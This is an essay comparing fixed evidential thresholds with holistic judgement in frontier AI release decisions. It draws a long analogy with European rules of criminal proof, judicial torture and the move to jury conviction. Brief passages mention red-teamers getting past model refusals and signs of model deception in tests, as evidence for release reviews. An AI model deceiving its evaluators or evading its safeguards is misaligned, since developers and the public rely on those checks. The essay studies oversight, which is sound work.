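# Fixed Evidential Thresholds or Holistic Judgement in Decisions to Release AI Models

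## What does it take to decide that an AI model may be released?

A release decision is a decision to make an AI model available to users or to use it widely inside the company that built it. For the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, this is partly a decision about public safety, because a model that helps a biologist or a security engineer may also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the danger could come from a small number of such decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the ChatGPT developer's policy on these dangers, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

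Before release, someone has to decide whether the evidence of a model's safety is good enough. One way is to decide which tests, scores and documents to require before the results come in. The other is holistic judgement, in which experts weigh all the evidence together, with no weights or minimum fixed in advance. Real procedures tend to mix the two.

### Who decides, and when

Usually the company that built the model decides. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads a report on what the model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, a second report on those safeguards. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. Constantin (2026), in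 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the framework was under revision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar arrangement in an earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Its chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided, then had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and a separate trust before going ahead. In both companies, the people who judge the evidence work for the company that stands to gain from the release.

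An AI model usually needs approval more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies approve this than about how they approve public releases. A change to a model already on the market can also call for a new decision, for example if the company wants to publish the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run and alter it themselves.

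### What the decider has to go on

The easiest evidence to collect comes from automated capability tests, which score a model on a set of questions or tasks. But the score reflects only what the testers managed to get out of the model. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question scores zero, just like a model that does not know the answer. Testers therefore try to bring out the most that a model can do, which is called elicitation. They use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better technique.

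The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among the large developers, describes how testers build on such scores. If a new model does consistently worse in biology than an older one that the company already judged safe, that may be enough. If it does better, testers can check whether it supplies a bottleneck skill, one whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as competence at the laboratory bench. The most demanding method is to simulate a large part of the attack. Novices attempt stand-ins for the real steps, some with the model and some without, and the difference in success rates measures how much the model helps. Developers also hire specialists to try to misuse the model, a practice known as red-teaming.

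If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the decider also needs evidence about the safeguards, such as how much effort red-teamers need to get past the refusals and how quickly the company closes a loophole once it knows of one. Evidence about the model's behaviour matters too, including signs of deception in test environments and reports from users of earlier releases. Some evidence comes from outside reviewers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine, from inside the company, its models' alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring.

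This evidence leaves more to inference than the evidence for an aircraft control system, for example, which engineers build to a specification and can check part by part. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI developers train a model first and find out afterwards what it can do. The model's behaviour also varies with the wording of a request and with later changes to the model. Whoever decides on its release must judge from samples of its behaviour how it will act in millions of future conversations.

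### Three kinds of threshold

Discussions of release often mention "thresholds", a word that covers three different things. To distinguish them, suppose a company has a biology test of 100 problems. In each one, the model reads a description of a failed laboratory experiment and has to identify what went wrong.

A **capability threshold** is a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The company's might read: "The model can give a person with basic technical training substantial help in making a known biological weapon." (OpenAI's "High" level for biology is close to this.) This description doesn't mention the test or a score.

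An **evidential threshold** is a requirement, fixed in advance, for the kind or amount of evidence needed before drawing a conclusion. An example is "We may conclude that a model is below the capability threshold only if a version of it that does not refuse scores under 50 on the test and two outside biologists have read its answers."

A **risk threshold** is the highest probability or expected amount of harm that the decider will accept. For example, the decider might require that release add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the annual probability of a successful biological attack.

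Suppose one model scores 43 and the biologists have read its answers. The company can then conclude that this model is below the capability threshold. If a second model scores 57, the company can't conclude this, but it also hasn't shown that the model can help anyone make a weapon, because the test may be easier than real laboratory work.

Even if further study shows that the second model has the dangerous ability, its risk still depends on who uses it. Suppose analysts expect ten serious attempts a year by novices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and 3 in 10,000 with it. The model then adds about 10 × 2/10,000, or 2 in 1,000 a year, which is twice the limit. If the company screens its users and keeps three in four of these attackers away from the model, the added risk falls to 5 in 10,000, half the limit, even though the model still scores 57 and is as capable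 as before.

The arithmetic of risk is easy, but the inputs are guesses, so AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. Other industries set numerical risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base a decision on. They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The drawback, as Ziosi and colleagues note, is that a capability threshold can miss things outside the model, such as how many capable attackers there are.

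At OpenAI, a test score alone does not determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The company's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. These scores inform the Safety Advisory Group but do not bind it. The finding also reflects, in OpenAI's words, "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In September 2026, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra met the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The finding meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, but it could not establish how much risk would remain with those safeguards in place.

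### Safety cases

Someone still has to connect the test results to the claim that release is safe. A safety case does this in writing. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give it four parts: the objective that the system must meet, the argument that it does so, the evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. For the model that scored 43, a miniature might run:

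- **Scope:** registered users reach the model through the company's website, for six months or until the company retrains it.
- **Objective:** the model adds no more than 1 in 1,000 a year to the probability of a successful biological attack.
- **Argument:** novices fail at the laboratory bench, and the model cannot give them the help they would need there.
- **Evidence:** the model scored 43 on the laboratory test, and two outside biologists read its answers.
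- **Evidence:** in a trial, novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine.

A real safety case would be far longer, and its objective might be much stricter. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the risk becomes unacceptable when the model has a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sketch also includes an expiry condition. Because users will find ways to get more out of the model after release, the developer allows for a certain amount of improvement and must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance.

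The format is useful because it exposes the weak step, which in the miniature is the argument. If some novices can manage the bench work, or can hire someone who can, the conclusion could be false even if both items of evidence are sound. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe. But a safety case can cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that it may create a false sense of safety where the risks are numerous or hard to model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

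A safety case does not settle the choice between fixed requirements and holistic judgement. Its objective can be a number set years earlier, but reviewers still have to judge whether the argument succeeds.

### Rules or judgement

One argument for fixed requirements is that developers and regulators can plan for a pass mark they know a year ahead. Another is that outsiders can check them more easily. Buhl and colleagues, who compare specific rules with safety cases as tools of regulation, observe that a short public rule is easier to scrutinise than a long technical argument that may be partly secret. Fixed requirements can also make judgements about different models comparable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer about a model. Without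 something like this, two companies can both announce that their models pose an acceptable risk and mean quite different things by it.

Fixed requirements also promise some resistance to pressure. A week before a launch, with a competitor's model already on sale, people who want to go ahead will find reasons to think a worrying result unimportant. One of the arguments that Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds is that they prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and the same thought applies to evidential thresholds. It is harder to explain away a score of 57 if everyone agreed on 50 in the spring. (A company that can rewrite its own rules in the autumn gets less of this protection.)

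Defenders of holistic judgement reply that experts still have little confidence about which precise measures would make a frontier model safe enough, and that a rule written for this year's models may be useless for next year's. Using judgement, decision-makers can adapt the assessment to each case. For example, the Frontier Model Forum says that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even if it looks weaker on the usual tests.

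People using judgement can also consider all the evidence, not only the items a rule names. Suppose the model that scored 43 did badly because a software fault cut off half its answers. If the two biologists read the answers and no rule covers software faults, the model has met the evidential threshold, but any competent expert would throw the result out and run the test again.

Under either method, the decider can wrongly release a model that is not safe enough or wrongly refuse to release one that is. A wrong refusal also harms people, since the ability to find flaws in software helps those who repair it as much as those who attack it. With the same evidence, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other. If the company lowers the highest score it will accept from 50 to 40, the model that scored 43 no longer qualifies, which is a gain if the model was dangerous and a loss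 if it was harmless. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time and money. Wrong refusals are harder to discover than wrong releases, because a wrong release may come to light through the harm that follows, while nobody sees the repaired software or the medicines that a withheld model would have helped to produce.

Criminal courts face a similar pair of errors, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, and they have tried both fixed evidential thresholds and holistic judgement. European judges once needed two eyewitnesses or a confession before they could impose the most severe punishments. Later judges could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, though some fixed rules survived. The courts are a useful comparison because they have used both methods for far longer than AI developers have.

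## How did fixed rules of proof work in European courts, and how did they fail?

Between the thirteenth and eighteenth centuries, courts across much of continental Europe tried serious crimes under Roman-canon law, which university scholars and Church lawyers had assembled from ancient Roman texts and Church law. A judge could impose death or maiming, the "blood punishments", only with full proof, which meant either the testimony of two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or a confession. Other evidence could start or prolong an investigation, but in principle no amount of it could support a blood punishment.

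### Why the rules arose

Earlier courts had often settled doubtful cases by ordeal. The accused might carry a hot iron, and people took the state of the burn some days later as God's verdict. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a general assembly of the Western Church, forbade priests to take part in ordeals. Ordeals could not continue for long without priests, so human judges had to decide these cases themselves, including whether the accused should die.

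The legal historian John Langbein (1978), in *Torture and Plea Bargaining*, argues that people would accept a human judge in God's place only if the law left him almost nothing to decide. Any judge could count two eyewitnesses, but if a bloody dagger was found in the suspect's bag, he would have to decide whether to infer guilt from it. The Italian jurists who designed the system therefore barred judges from using circumstantial evidence to decide guilt.

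Fraher (1989), in *Conviction According to Conscience*, doubts that medieval people found human judgement so hard to accept. He found from their debates that some law professors at Bologna wanted to give judges more freedom. Church lawyers had also known about the difficulties of the two-witness rule for at least fifty years before the council met. Fraher thinks jurists defended the rule because judges had good reasons to abuse their power and little else restrained them. These jurists taught that a judge must follow the law and the evidence presented to him, not his conscience, and that it is better to let the guilty go than to punish the innocent.

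Mirjan Damaška's *Evaluation of Evidence* (2019) points to the organisation of the Church's courts, where higher judges supervised lower ones. A superior reading the file could see whether it contained two witness statements, but he could not check the impression another judge had formed of the witnesses. (Buhl and colleagues see a similar advantage in short public rules for AI.) Damaška also thinks that Christian moral theology made such rules more attractive where the sentence meant bloodshed. On any of these accounts, the rule let a judge base a death sentence on something that did not look like his own opinion.

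### What each kind of evidence allowed

The Carolina, the criminal code that Emperor Charles V issued for the Holy Roman Empire in 1532, sets out the system in practical detail. The German text is in e-archiv.li's *peinliche halsgerichtsordnung*. The code attached a consequence to each kind of evidence:

| Evidence against the accused | What the court could do |
|---|---|
| Two or three good eyewitnesses | Convict, even if the accused still denied the crime |
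| A confession that the judge had checked and the accused had repeated | Convict |
| One good eyewitness to the crime itself | Torture |
| One strong sign, such as a bloody weapon, proved by two good witnesses | Torture |
| Several weaker signs | Torture, if the judges thought them as weighty as one strong sign |
| One weaker sign, such as a bad reputation | Neither |

One good eyewitness counted as a half proof. Jurists called circumstantial evidence "signs", or *indicia*. The weaker signs included a bad reputation, a motive, flight, and clothes or a horse like those of the person seen at the crime. Judges also had to weigh any evidence in the accused's favour. If the grounds for suspicion outweighed it, they could order torture, and if they were in doubt, they had to ask legal scholars for advice.

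Some jurists assigned numerical values to evidence. In Langbein's example, a suspect has both the bloody dagger and the stolen goods. Each counts as a quarter proof, and together they make the half proof needed for torture. Under article 22 of the Carolina, such signs could lead to torture, but no number of them could justify a blood punishment, which required a confession or witnesses.

### One witness and a bloodstained knife

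Suppose a miller dies of a stab wound behind his mill. A neighbour of good reputation swears he saw a carter named Veit stab the miller. Two other men saw Veit hurrying away a few minutes later with a bloodstained knife. Veit denies everything.

The court cannot convict him. The neighbour supplies half a proof, and the knife is a strong sign with the required two witnesses, so either would justify torture. Together they still justify nothing more. (If the neighbour had only seen Veit run from the mill, he would be a single witness to a sign, and the Carolina required two.)

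Before any torture, the judge must ask Veit whether he can prove his innocence, especially by showing that he was somewhere else, because, according to the code, an innocent person may be too simple or too frightened to think of it. If Veit answers that he had just slaughtered a pig, the court must look into that too, and it must pay for the inquiry if neither he nor his family can. The torture can begin only if he fails to prove his innocence. The Carolina leaves the severity of the torture to "a good, reasonable judge". The clerk may write down only what Veit says once the torturer has stopped.

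If Veit confesses, his examiners ask why he did it, when, with what weapon, what he took from the miller and where he put it. They must not suggest the answers. The judge then sends someone to check the details, because the code treats a confession as reliable when it contains facts that no innocent person could know. For example, if Veit says he threw the miller's purse into the millrace, someone has to look for it there.

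On the second day after the torture, or later, officials bring Veit to another room, read the confession to him and ask whether it is true. The law required a voluntary confession, and Langbein explains that jurists treated words spoken under torture as involuntary unless the accused repeated them freely. However, if Veit withdraws his confession while the original suspicion still stands, article 57 sends him back to be tortured again. If he gives reasons that lead the judge to believe he confessed in error, the judge can instead let him try to prove it. Most people in his position would have understood that withdrawing a confession could mean more torture, so the repetition was not really free.

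The check on details had a similar weakness. If nobody finds the purse, Veit may have invented the story to stop the pain. But article 55 allowed the judge to rebuke the prisoner and torture him again, because its drafters were thinking of guilty people who give false details in the hope of looking innocent. A false detail could therefore prolong an innocent man's torture when it ought to have counted in his favour.

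If the purse turns up and Veit confirms his confession, the court condemns him to death. If he does not confess under torture, the court cannot convict him, although the evidence against him is the same as when he was arrested. Jurists held that he had "purged" the evidence by enduring the torture, and the court had to free him unless new evidence appeared. The Carolina requires him to pay for his food in prison, on the ground that he had brought the suspicion on himself. A second good eyewitness would have allowed the court to condemn him without torture, but because there is only one, whether he lives depends on how much pain he can bear.

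### Did the high bar create the demand for torture?

Langbein thinks the strict standard of proof led courts to use torture. The rules required two eyewitnesses or a confession, but most murderers neither kill in public nor confess out of remorse. He argues that no society would go on releasing them for long, so the courts had to find a way around their own standard. They could not supply a missing eyewitness, but they could force a suspect to confess. Torture became a routine part of procedure, with its own treatises and safeguards. Critics pointed out from the Middle Ages onwards that it made innocent people confess, but courts kept it because the rules left them no tolerable alternative.

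The comparison with England supports him. English juries could convict on circumstantial evidence, and English criminal courts never made torture a regular part of their procedure.

Fraher shows that thirteenth-century Italy had other ways round the rule. Many city governments gave their magistrates *arbitrium*, broad discretion to depart from the ordinary law. According to Thomas de Piperata, who taught law at Bologna in the 1260s and 1270s, a magistrate with this power could convict on one good witness together with a public outcry against the accused. Such a magistrate might have been able to convict Veit without a confession.

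Courts also tortured people against whom they had hardly any evidence. Albertus Gandinus, a judge who finished an influential manual of criminal law in 1299, discussed a poor man of bad reputation whom the public began to accuse only after his arrest. There was no other evidence against him. Gandinus thought the judge should torture him anyway, partly to deter others. Foreigners and poor people without family connections ran the greatest risk of such treatment, while more prosperous suspects could often go into exile. The evidential rule therefore does not fully explain torture, but it does explain why a confession was so valuable to a judge who already had a strong case and wanted a death sentence.

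Langbein used the same reasoning to explain why torture declined. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), he argued that torture had been losing its importance since the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when courts began to make more use of imprisonment and forced labour. Full proof was required only for blood punishments, so a judge could impose these "extraordinary" punishments, as imprisonment and forced labour were called, on lesser evidence if it persuaded him. Langbein rejected as a "fairy tale" the usual account among historians, which gave the credit to eighteenth-century critics such as Beccaria and Voltaire.

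He compares the Carolina with the Austrian criminal code of 1769, which still required two witnesses or a confession for a death sentence. But if the evidence was too weak for torture, or if the accused had endured torture without confessing, the judge could impose a lesser punishment. An Austrian judge who believed the neighbour and the two men who saw the knife could have sent Veit to forced labour even if Veit never confessed. Once judges could do this, he argues, they had much less reason to torture anyone, and governments could abolish torture without letting murderers go free.

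In *The Death of Legal Torture* (1978), a review of Langbein's book, Damaška objected that lesser punishment on incomplete proof was much older than Langbein had suggested. If medieval judges could already punish people this way and still used torture, that option alone cannot explain why torture declined centuries later. Italian evidence that Fraher published afterwards supports his objection. Gandinus rejected circumstantial evidence as a basis for physical punishment but accepted it for a fine, and described this as common practice.

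Langbein's account can survive in a weaker form. The punishments available on lesser proof may have become more severe. A magistrate who wanted to make an example of a murderer would have found a fine or exile a poor substitute for execution. Years of forced labour came closer, and imprisonment for serious crime developed only from the Renaissance onwards. On this version, courts had long been able to punish on lesser proof, but for a long time those punishments were too mild to make torture unnecessary.

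### Could the rules force a judge to convict?

In the traditional account, a judge under Roman-canon law counted the evidence. If two witnesses testified against the accused, the judge had to impose a death sentence, whatever he thought of them. One nineteenth-century French historian compared this judge to a harpsichord, which sounds whenever someone strikes a key.

Damaška accepts only part of this picture. He agrees that the rules could stop judges from convicting people they thought guilty, but denies that the rules could make judges convict people they thought innocent. Roman-canon full proof was therefore a negative rule of proof, meaning that it forbade conviction without specified evidence but did not require conviction when that evidence existed.

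Damaška's argument rests on how judges decided whether they had two unimpeachable witnesses. According to Choo's (2020) review of *Evaluation of Evidence*, Damaška finds that judges had to look for contradictions in each account and watch for blushing, stuttering and hesitation. If a witness lied about one point, the judge could reject everything he had said. A judge therefore did not have to count a witness he disbelieved. Judges could also reject a coerced confession they found unreliable. They were supposed to have strong evidence of guilt before they ordered torture, so that a confession would confirm what they already believed.

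Parts of the Carolina fit this reading. Article 71 requires examiners to record whether a witness wavers and how he behaves, which would be pointless if his words counted automatically. The code also excludes paid witnesses and, if the other side objects, unknown witnesses whose honesty nobody has established. But under article 67, a court "shall" proceed to judgement once two or three credible witnesses have proved the crime. A judge who doubted the witnesses could refuse to call them credible, but he may have found it harder to acquit if he only felt that something was wrong and could not point to a specific fault.

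The sources also limit how much anyone can conclude. Damaška relies heavily on jurists' writings, which describe how a careful judge should behave. Hurried or brutal judges may have behaved differently. He acknowledges that the jurists often disagreed, and that many of their statements seem to concern an older type of trial in which a private accuser brought the case. Choo accepts the book's main argument and praises the book, with minor complaints. But he specialises in modern English evidence law and says he has limited expertise in legal history, so his approval is weak confirmation.

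The second claim, that the rules could block a conviction, is much less controversial. A few jurists would have allowed a blood punishment when other evidence was overwhelming, and court practice varied from place to place, but the main doctrine forbade it. The rules therefore helped protect innocent people from conviction, but they also led to more acquittals of the guilty. If courts had accepted this trade-off, the main harm would have been unpunished crime. Much of the harm came instead from what judges did when they found that trade-off unacceptable.

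### How the rules failed

**They excluded good evidence.** Thomas de Piperata described a case in which a man comes out of a room with only one door, pale and holding a bloody sword. People immediately find a body inside with a sword wound, but nobody saw the killing. Thomas considered this proof beyond doubt. Gandinus answered that none of the wise men he had met at Bologna or elsewhere would impose a physical punishment on such evidence.

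The rule graded evidence by its type, but the strength of evidence depends just as much on its circumstances. Two honest people who glimpsed a stranger at dusk might well be mistaken, yet their testimony counted as full proof if the judge found no fault in them. The evidence against the man with the sword was not full proof, even though he was very probably guilty. A longer list of recognised signs could not solve this problem, and the Carolina seems to have recognised that. It stated that it could not describe every suspicious circumstance and told judges to treat new ones by analogy. But it allowed this flexibility only in decisions about torture, not in decisions about guilt.

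Gandinus was cautious because he thought that circumstantial evidence hardly ever rules out every innocent explanation, and that Thomas was calling evidence "undoubted" when it was not. The man with the sword could have found the victim dying and pulled the weapon out. But the same objection applies to eyewitnesses, who can be wrong about whom they saw.

**Fixed rules encouraged magistrates to seek a confession over other evidence.** A magistrate with one eyewitness and a knife could look for someone who knew of a quarrel or could say where the knife came from. But such evidence would bring him no closer to a death sentence unless it led to a second eyewitness, while a confession would settle the case at once. Article 16 of the Carolina is an extreme example. If a criminal was caught in the act and brazenly denied it, the judge was to torture him into confessing so that the court could sentence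 him at the lowest possible cost.

The confession could be much weaker than the evidence that had led to it. Suppose that courts torture 100 suspects, of whom 80 are guilty. If three-quarters of the guilty confess and half of the innocent do, the courts obtain 70 confessions, 10 of them false. Before the torture, one suspect in five was innocent. Among those who confessed, it is one in seven. The courts have learned very little, yet the law now treats all 70 cases as fully proved, while 20 guilty people have held out and escaped conviction. (These figures are invented, since no one knows the true rates.)

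Honest checking of a confession's details would have improved the result, but Langbein describes how the checks failed. An examiner could unknowingly reveal a detail to the suspect, and an innocent person who knew something about the crime could give a convincing account. Some jurisdictions enforced the duty to verify confessions carelessly or not at all. The magistrate responsible for checking the confession was also the person who needed it. Two independent eyewitnesses are valuable because their testimony doesn't depend on what the court wants. A confession made under torture lacks that independence, but the rule gave it the same weight. AI developers face a milder form of this problem when a release depends on a single test result that their own staff produce.

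**The rules encouraged quiet evasion.** A witness could testify only to what he had perceived himself, which made it awkward to prove that a suspect had a bad reputation in the town, because a witness learns of reputations from other people. Thomas advised the court's clerk not to ask how the witness knew, but to prompt him to say that most people believed the accusation and that he had no idea where the belief began. Judges also used forbidden hearsay to decide what to ask the permitted witnesses and to assess their answers, as Choo reports from Damaška's book.

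Other forms of evasion affected the outcome of the trial more directly. Besides imposing extraordinary punishments, a judge could decline either to convict or fully to acquit. The accused then remained under surveillance and other restrictions, and the court could reopen the case if full proof appeared later. Lighter punishments on less certain evidence limited the damage of mistakes, and Veit would surely have preferred banishment to torture. But anyone whom a judge banished or kept under watch had lost the protection that the two-witness rule appeared to promise.

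Evasion also made the system harder to correct. The written law set a strict standard of proof, but in many cases the standard actually applied depended on magistrates' habits and how much pain they chose to inflict. Because the strict rule stayed in force on paper, lawyers could keep defending it as a safeguard for the innocent. Much of the system lasted until the nineteenth century, when most continental states abandoned it.

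## What replaced the fixed rules, and which of them survived?

France made the sharpest break with the old rules. In 1791 the revolutionary National Assembly transferred decisions about guilt in serious cases from professional judges to juries of twelve citizens chosen by lot. The jurors were to decide by their *intime conviction*, or inner conviction. This brought into modern continental law the principle of free evaluation, under which judges or jurors weigh the evidence without legal rules fixing its value.

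### The attack on legal proof

On 4 January 1791 the Assembly debated whether clerks should write down what witnesses told the jury. The speeches, printed in Rey, Démeunier and colleagues' *Discussion du projet de décret relatif à l'organisation des jurés*, soon turned to proof itself. Adrien Duport, who presented the plan for juries, had been a judge in one of the old royal courts, and he said that his conscience had never been easy when he relied on legal proof. He thought it absurd for lawmakers to settle in advance how to prove a fact they know nothing about. The two-witness rule endangered the public, because a murderer who made sure that nobody saw him could count on an acquittal. It endangered the accused too, since a court might condemn a man on the word of someone whom the judges would not have trusted to bring them a piece of news. (This last charge assumes that judges had to convict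 on witnesses they disbelieved, which Damaška denies.)

Duport also opposed written testimony. He thought jurors who expected to read the depositions later would pay less attention to the witnesses in front of them. They would also find it safer to follow the file than their own judgement, because the public could compare their verdict with it. In his view, a written record would bring legal proof back even if no statute mentioned it.

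François-Xavier Rey answered with a case he had seen. Two witnesses believed they had recognised a thief in the dark, and the court had him executed despite his protests of innocence. Eight days later, a man about to be executed for other crimes admitted the theft. The details he gave would have proved little alone, but with the written charges they left no doubt. The court cleared the dead man's name and awarded damages to his widow and children. Rey asked what such a family could do without a record. Another deputy, Goupil de Préfeln, predicted that people would say of jurors what they said of doctors, that the earth covers their blunders. He added that the English, whom Duport held up as a model, required a unanimous jury, while the French plan required only ten votes out of twelve.

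Rey's story weakened the case for the old rules as much as the case for the new plan, since the innocent man had two witnesses against him. But it was a good argument for keeping records, and France returned to it more than two centuries later.

Duport's side won. The law of September 1791, which Berger (2024) quotes in *De l'arbitraire des juges à l'intime conviction des jurés*, made each juror swear to decide by his conscience and his inner conviction. Under an instruction of the same autumn, reprinted by Ambos (2023) in *«Intime conviction» in Germany*, jurors were to ask themselves, in silence, what impression the evidence and the defence had made on their reason, and then to answer a single question: "Have you an inner conviction?" They did not have to accept as true whatever a certain number of witnesses swore, or treat a fact as unproved without certain documents or signs. Nor did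 they have to explain how they had convinced themselves, and they gave no reasons for their verdict. Blanc (2005), the president of a Paris criminal court, described in *La preuve aux assises* how judges still read a shorter version of this text aloud before the jurors withdrew.

In England, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham turned similar objections into a general theory. As Lee (2025) explains in *The Pursuit of Truth and the Justification in Legal Fact-Finding*, Bentham thought that the direct aim of procedure was "rectitude of decision", the correct application of good laws to true facts. A rule that excludes or discounts a whole category of evidence stops the court from finding out whether a particular item is reliable. Bentham would therefore admit all relevant evidence unless hearing it caused a greater injustice, for example through delay or expense. When some lawyers replied that the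 rules gave the accused a fair chance, Bentham called this the fox-hunter's reason, because hunters give the fox a head start.

Lee objects that Bentham expected people to reason well without legal rules, although unregulated reasoning often amplifies bias. Bentham's argument is still very strong against a rule that gave no weight to the pale man with the bloody sword, since anyone could see that the evidence was good. It is weaker where people regularly overrate some kind of evidence, because a rule can then prevent a repeated mistake.

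### Why jurors and not judges

The Assembly could have kept the existing judges and freed them from the rules of proof, but the deputies did not trust the judges. In a notorious case of 1762, a Toulouse court had Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant, executed for murdering his son, and the king's council later quashed the judgment. Berger argues that the number of such scandals mattered less than the loss of public confidence they caused.

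Duport's remedy, proposed in 1790, was to split each judgment in two. He compared a judgment to a syllogism, with the fact as one premise and the law as the other. If jurors established the fact, the judge would only apply the law to it, which would leave him almost no freedom and let anyone see his mistakes. Charles Chabroud, a lawyer from Grenoble, added that a judge who decides both questions can adjust the facts to suit the law he has in mind.

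This gave jurors the part of the work that was hardest to check. Duport trusted them with it because they would come from the same social condition as the parties and might later be litigants themselves. The accused could also reject many of them without giving a reason, which he expected would remove incompetent or suspect jurors and make bribery impossible. He thought it risky to let professional judges decide the facts because they were loyal to one another as a body.

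Only one deputy, Dominique Garat, openly opposed juries. He asked whether jurors would judge facts without any rules. If so, he said, the French might as well trust their lives to trial by fire and water, as their barbarous ancestors had done. Berger thinks Garat saw something his colleagues preferred not to say, which is that inner conviction gave jurors the discretion that judges had held before. In one respect jurors had more discretion, because legal proof had still constrained judges in at least one court. Just before the Revolution, judges at the royal court in Aix based at most 13 per cent of their decisions on inner conviction.

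Juries were also less representative of ordinary people than the speeches had suggested. They consisted mainly of lawyers, officials, business owners and other prominent people, so a poor defendant seldom faced jurors of his own social standing. They tried only serious crimes, while elected judges dealt with offences that carried up to two years in prison, which made up nearly half of all criminal cases.

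Most arguments for jurors concern their independence. These arguments give some reason to expect jurors to resist the government, but much less reason to expect them to assess a witness or a confession correctly.

### A legal minimum and a personal conviction

Robespierre had proposed a compromise in the debate with Rey and colleagues. He wanted written depositions, and he wanted courts to convict only if the proofs required by law were present and did not contradict the judges' own knowledge and inner conviction. He said the law must watch judges more closely than anyone else, but he accepted that a judge may have good reason to distrust two witnesses whose testimony meets the legal standard.

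This is a negative rule of proof joined to a requirement of personal conviction. The difference from the alternatives appears only when the rule and the judge disagree, as in two versions of the case against Veit, the carter accused of stabbing a miller:

| Evidence against Veit | Strict legal proof, as Duport described it | Negative rule with personal conviction | Free evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
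| Two eyewitnesses whom the law accepts but the judge doubts | Convict | Acquit | Acquit |
| One eyewitness and a bloodstained knife, which convince the judge | Acquit | Acquit | Convict |

A company follows the same pattern if it requires a model to score under 50 on a biology test before calling it safe, but can still withhold that label if its experts have other concerns.

The Assembly rejected Robespierre's proposal, but the idea lasted longer in the German states. Its best-known advocate was Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach, who drafted Bavaria's criminal code of 1813. Supporters thought the idea gave two protections, while each of the other systems gave only one. The legal minimum restrained judges who might be arbitrary or too willing to please the ruler who employed them. The need for personal conviction meant that nobody would be executed merely because two witnesses had testified against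 them.

German jurists also distrusted French juries, partly because the Revolutionary Tribunal, which had sent so many people to the guillotine, was a jury court. Feuerbach compared jurors who relied on instinct to a meeting of Quakers waiting for a ray of light. By 1825, as Ambos shows, he accepted that a jury could work with rules of proof, but he thought its verdicts would turn like a weathervane without them.

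Several states adopted versions of the negative rule. Baden's code of 1845 required both a minimum of evidence and a judge who was convinced. Bavaria allowed a conviction on circumstantial evidence alone, but never a death sentence. But most German states gave up the rule around the middle of the century.

The most influential criticism came from Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a legal scholar who was then Prussia's minister for legislation. He argued that our certainty about a fact depends on many details, which combine differently in every case, so no general rule can specify when they are enough. Judges would still follow the ordinary rules of logic and experience, but they would find and apply these rules themselves. He also thought the accused no longer needed the protection of legal proof once trials were public and witnesses spoke in open court.

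Other jurists pointed to the growing importance of intention in criminal law. Two neighbours who see Veit stab the miller cannot see whether he planned it. A court has to infer that from circumstantial evidence, which the old rules had ranked below eyewitness testimony.

Critics also said that the negative rule was either useless or harmful. When the judge is convinced of guilt, the rule changes nothing if the legal minimum of evidence is present, and makes him acquit someone he believes to be guilty if it is missing. This is correct, but the rule is meant to force such acquittals because the judge may be wrong. The criticism succeeds only if judges are more reliable than the rule in cases where the two conflict, and nobody in this debate had the figures to settle that.

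### Judges who must explain themselves

Prussia's law of 17 July 1846 let professional judges evaluate evidence freely, without first creating a jury. Judges were to decide by their free conviction, drawn from the whole proceedings. Section 261 of Germany's current Code of Criminal Procedure uses almost the same words. At first Prussia kept the old rules of proof for cases that could end in death or life imprisonment. If the proof fell short of those rules, the court could impose life imprisonment instead of death, or a fixed term instead of life, much as earlier judges had imposed "extraordinary" punishments on incomplete proof. Many German states introduced juries from 1848, but since 1924 Germany has used professional judges, who sit and vote with lay members in the more serious cases.

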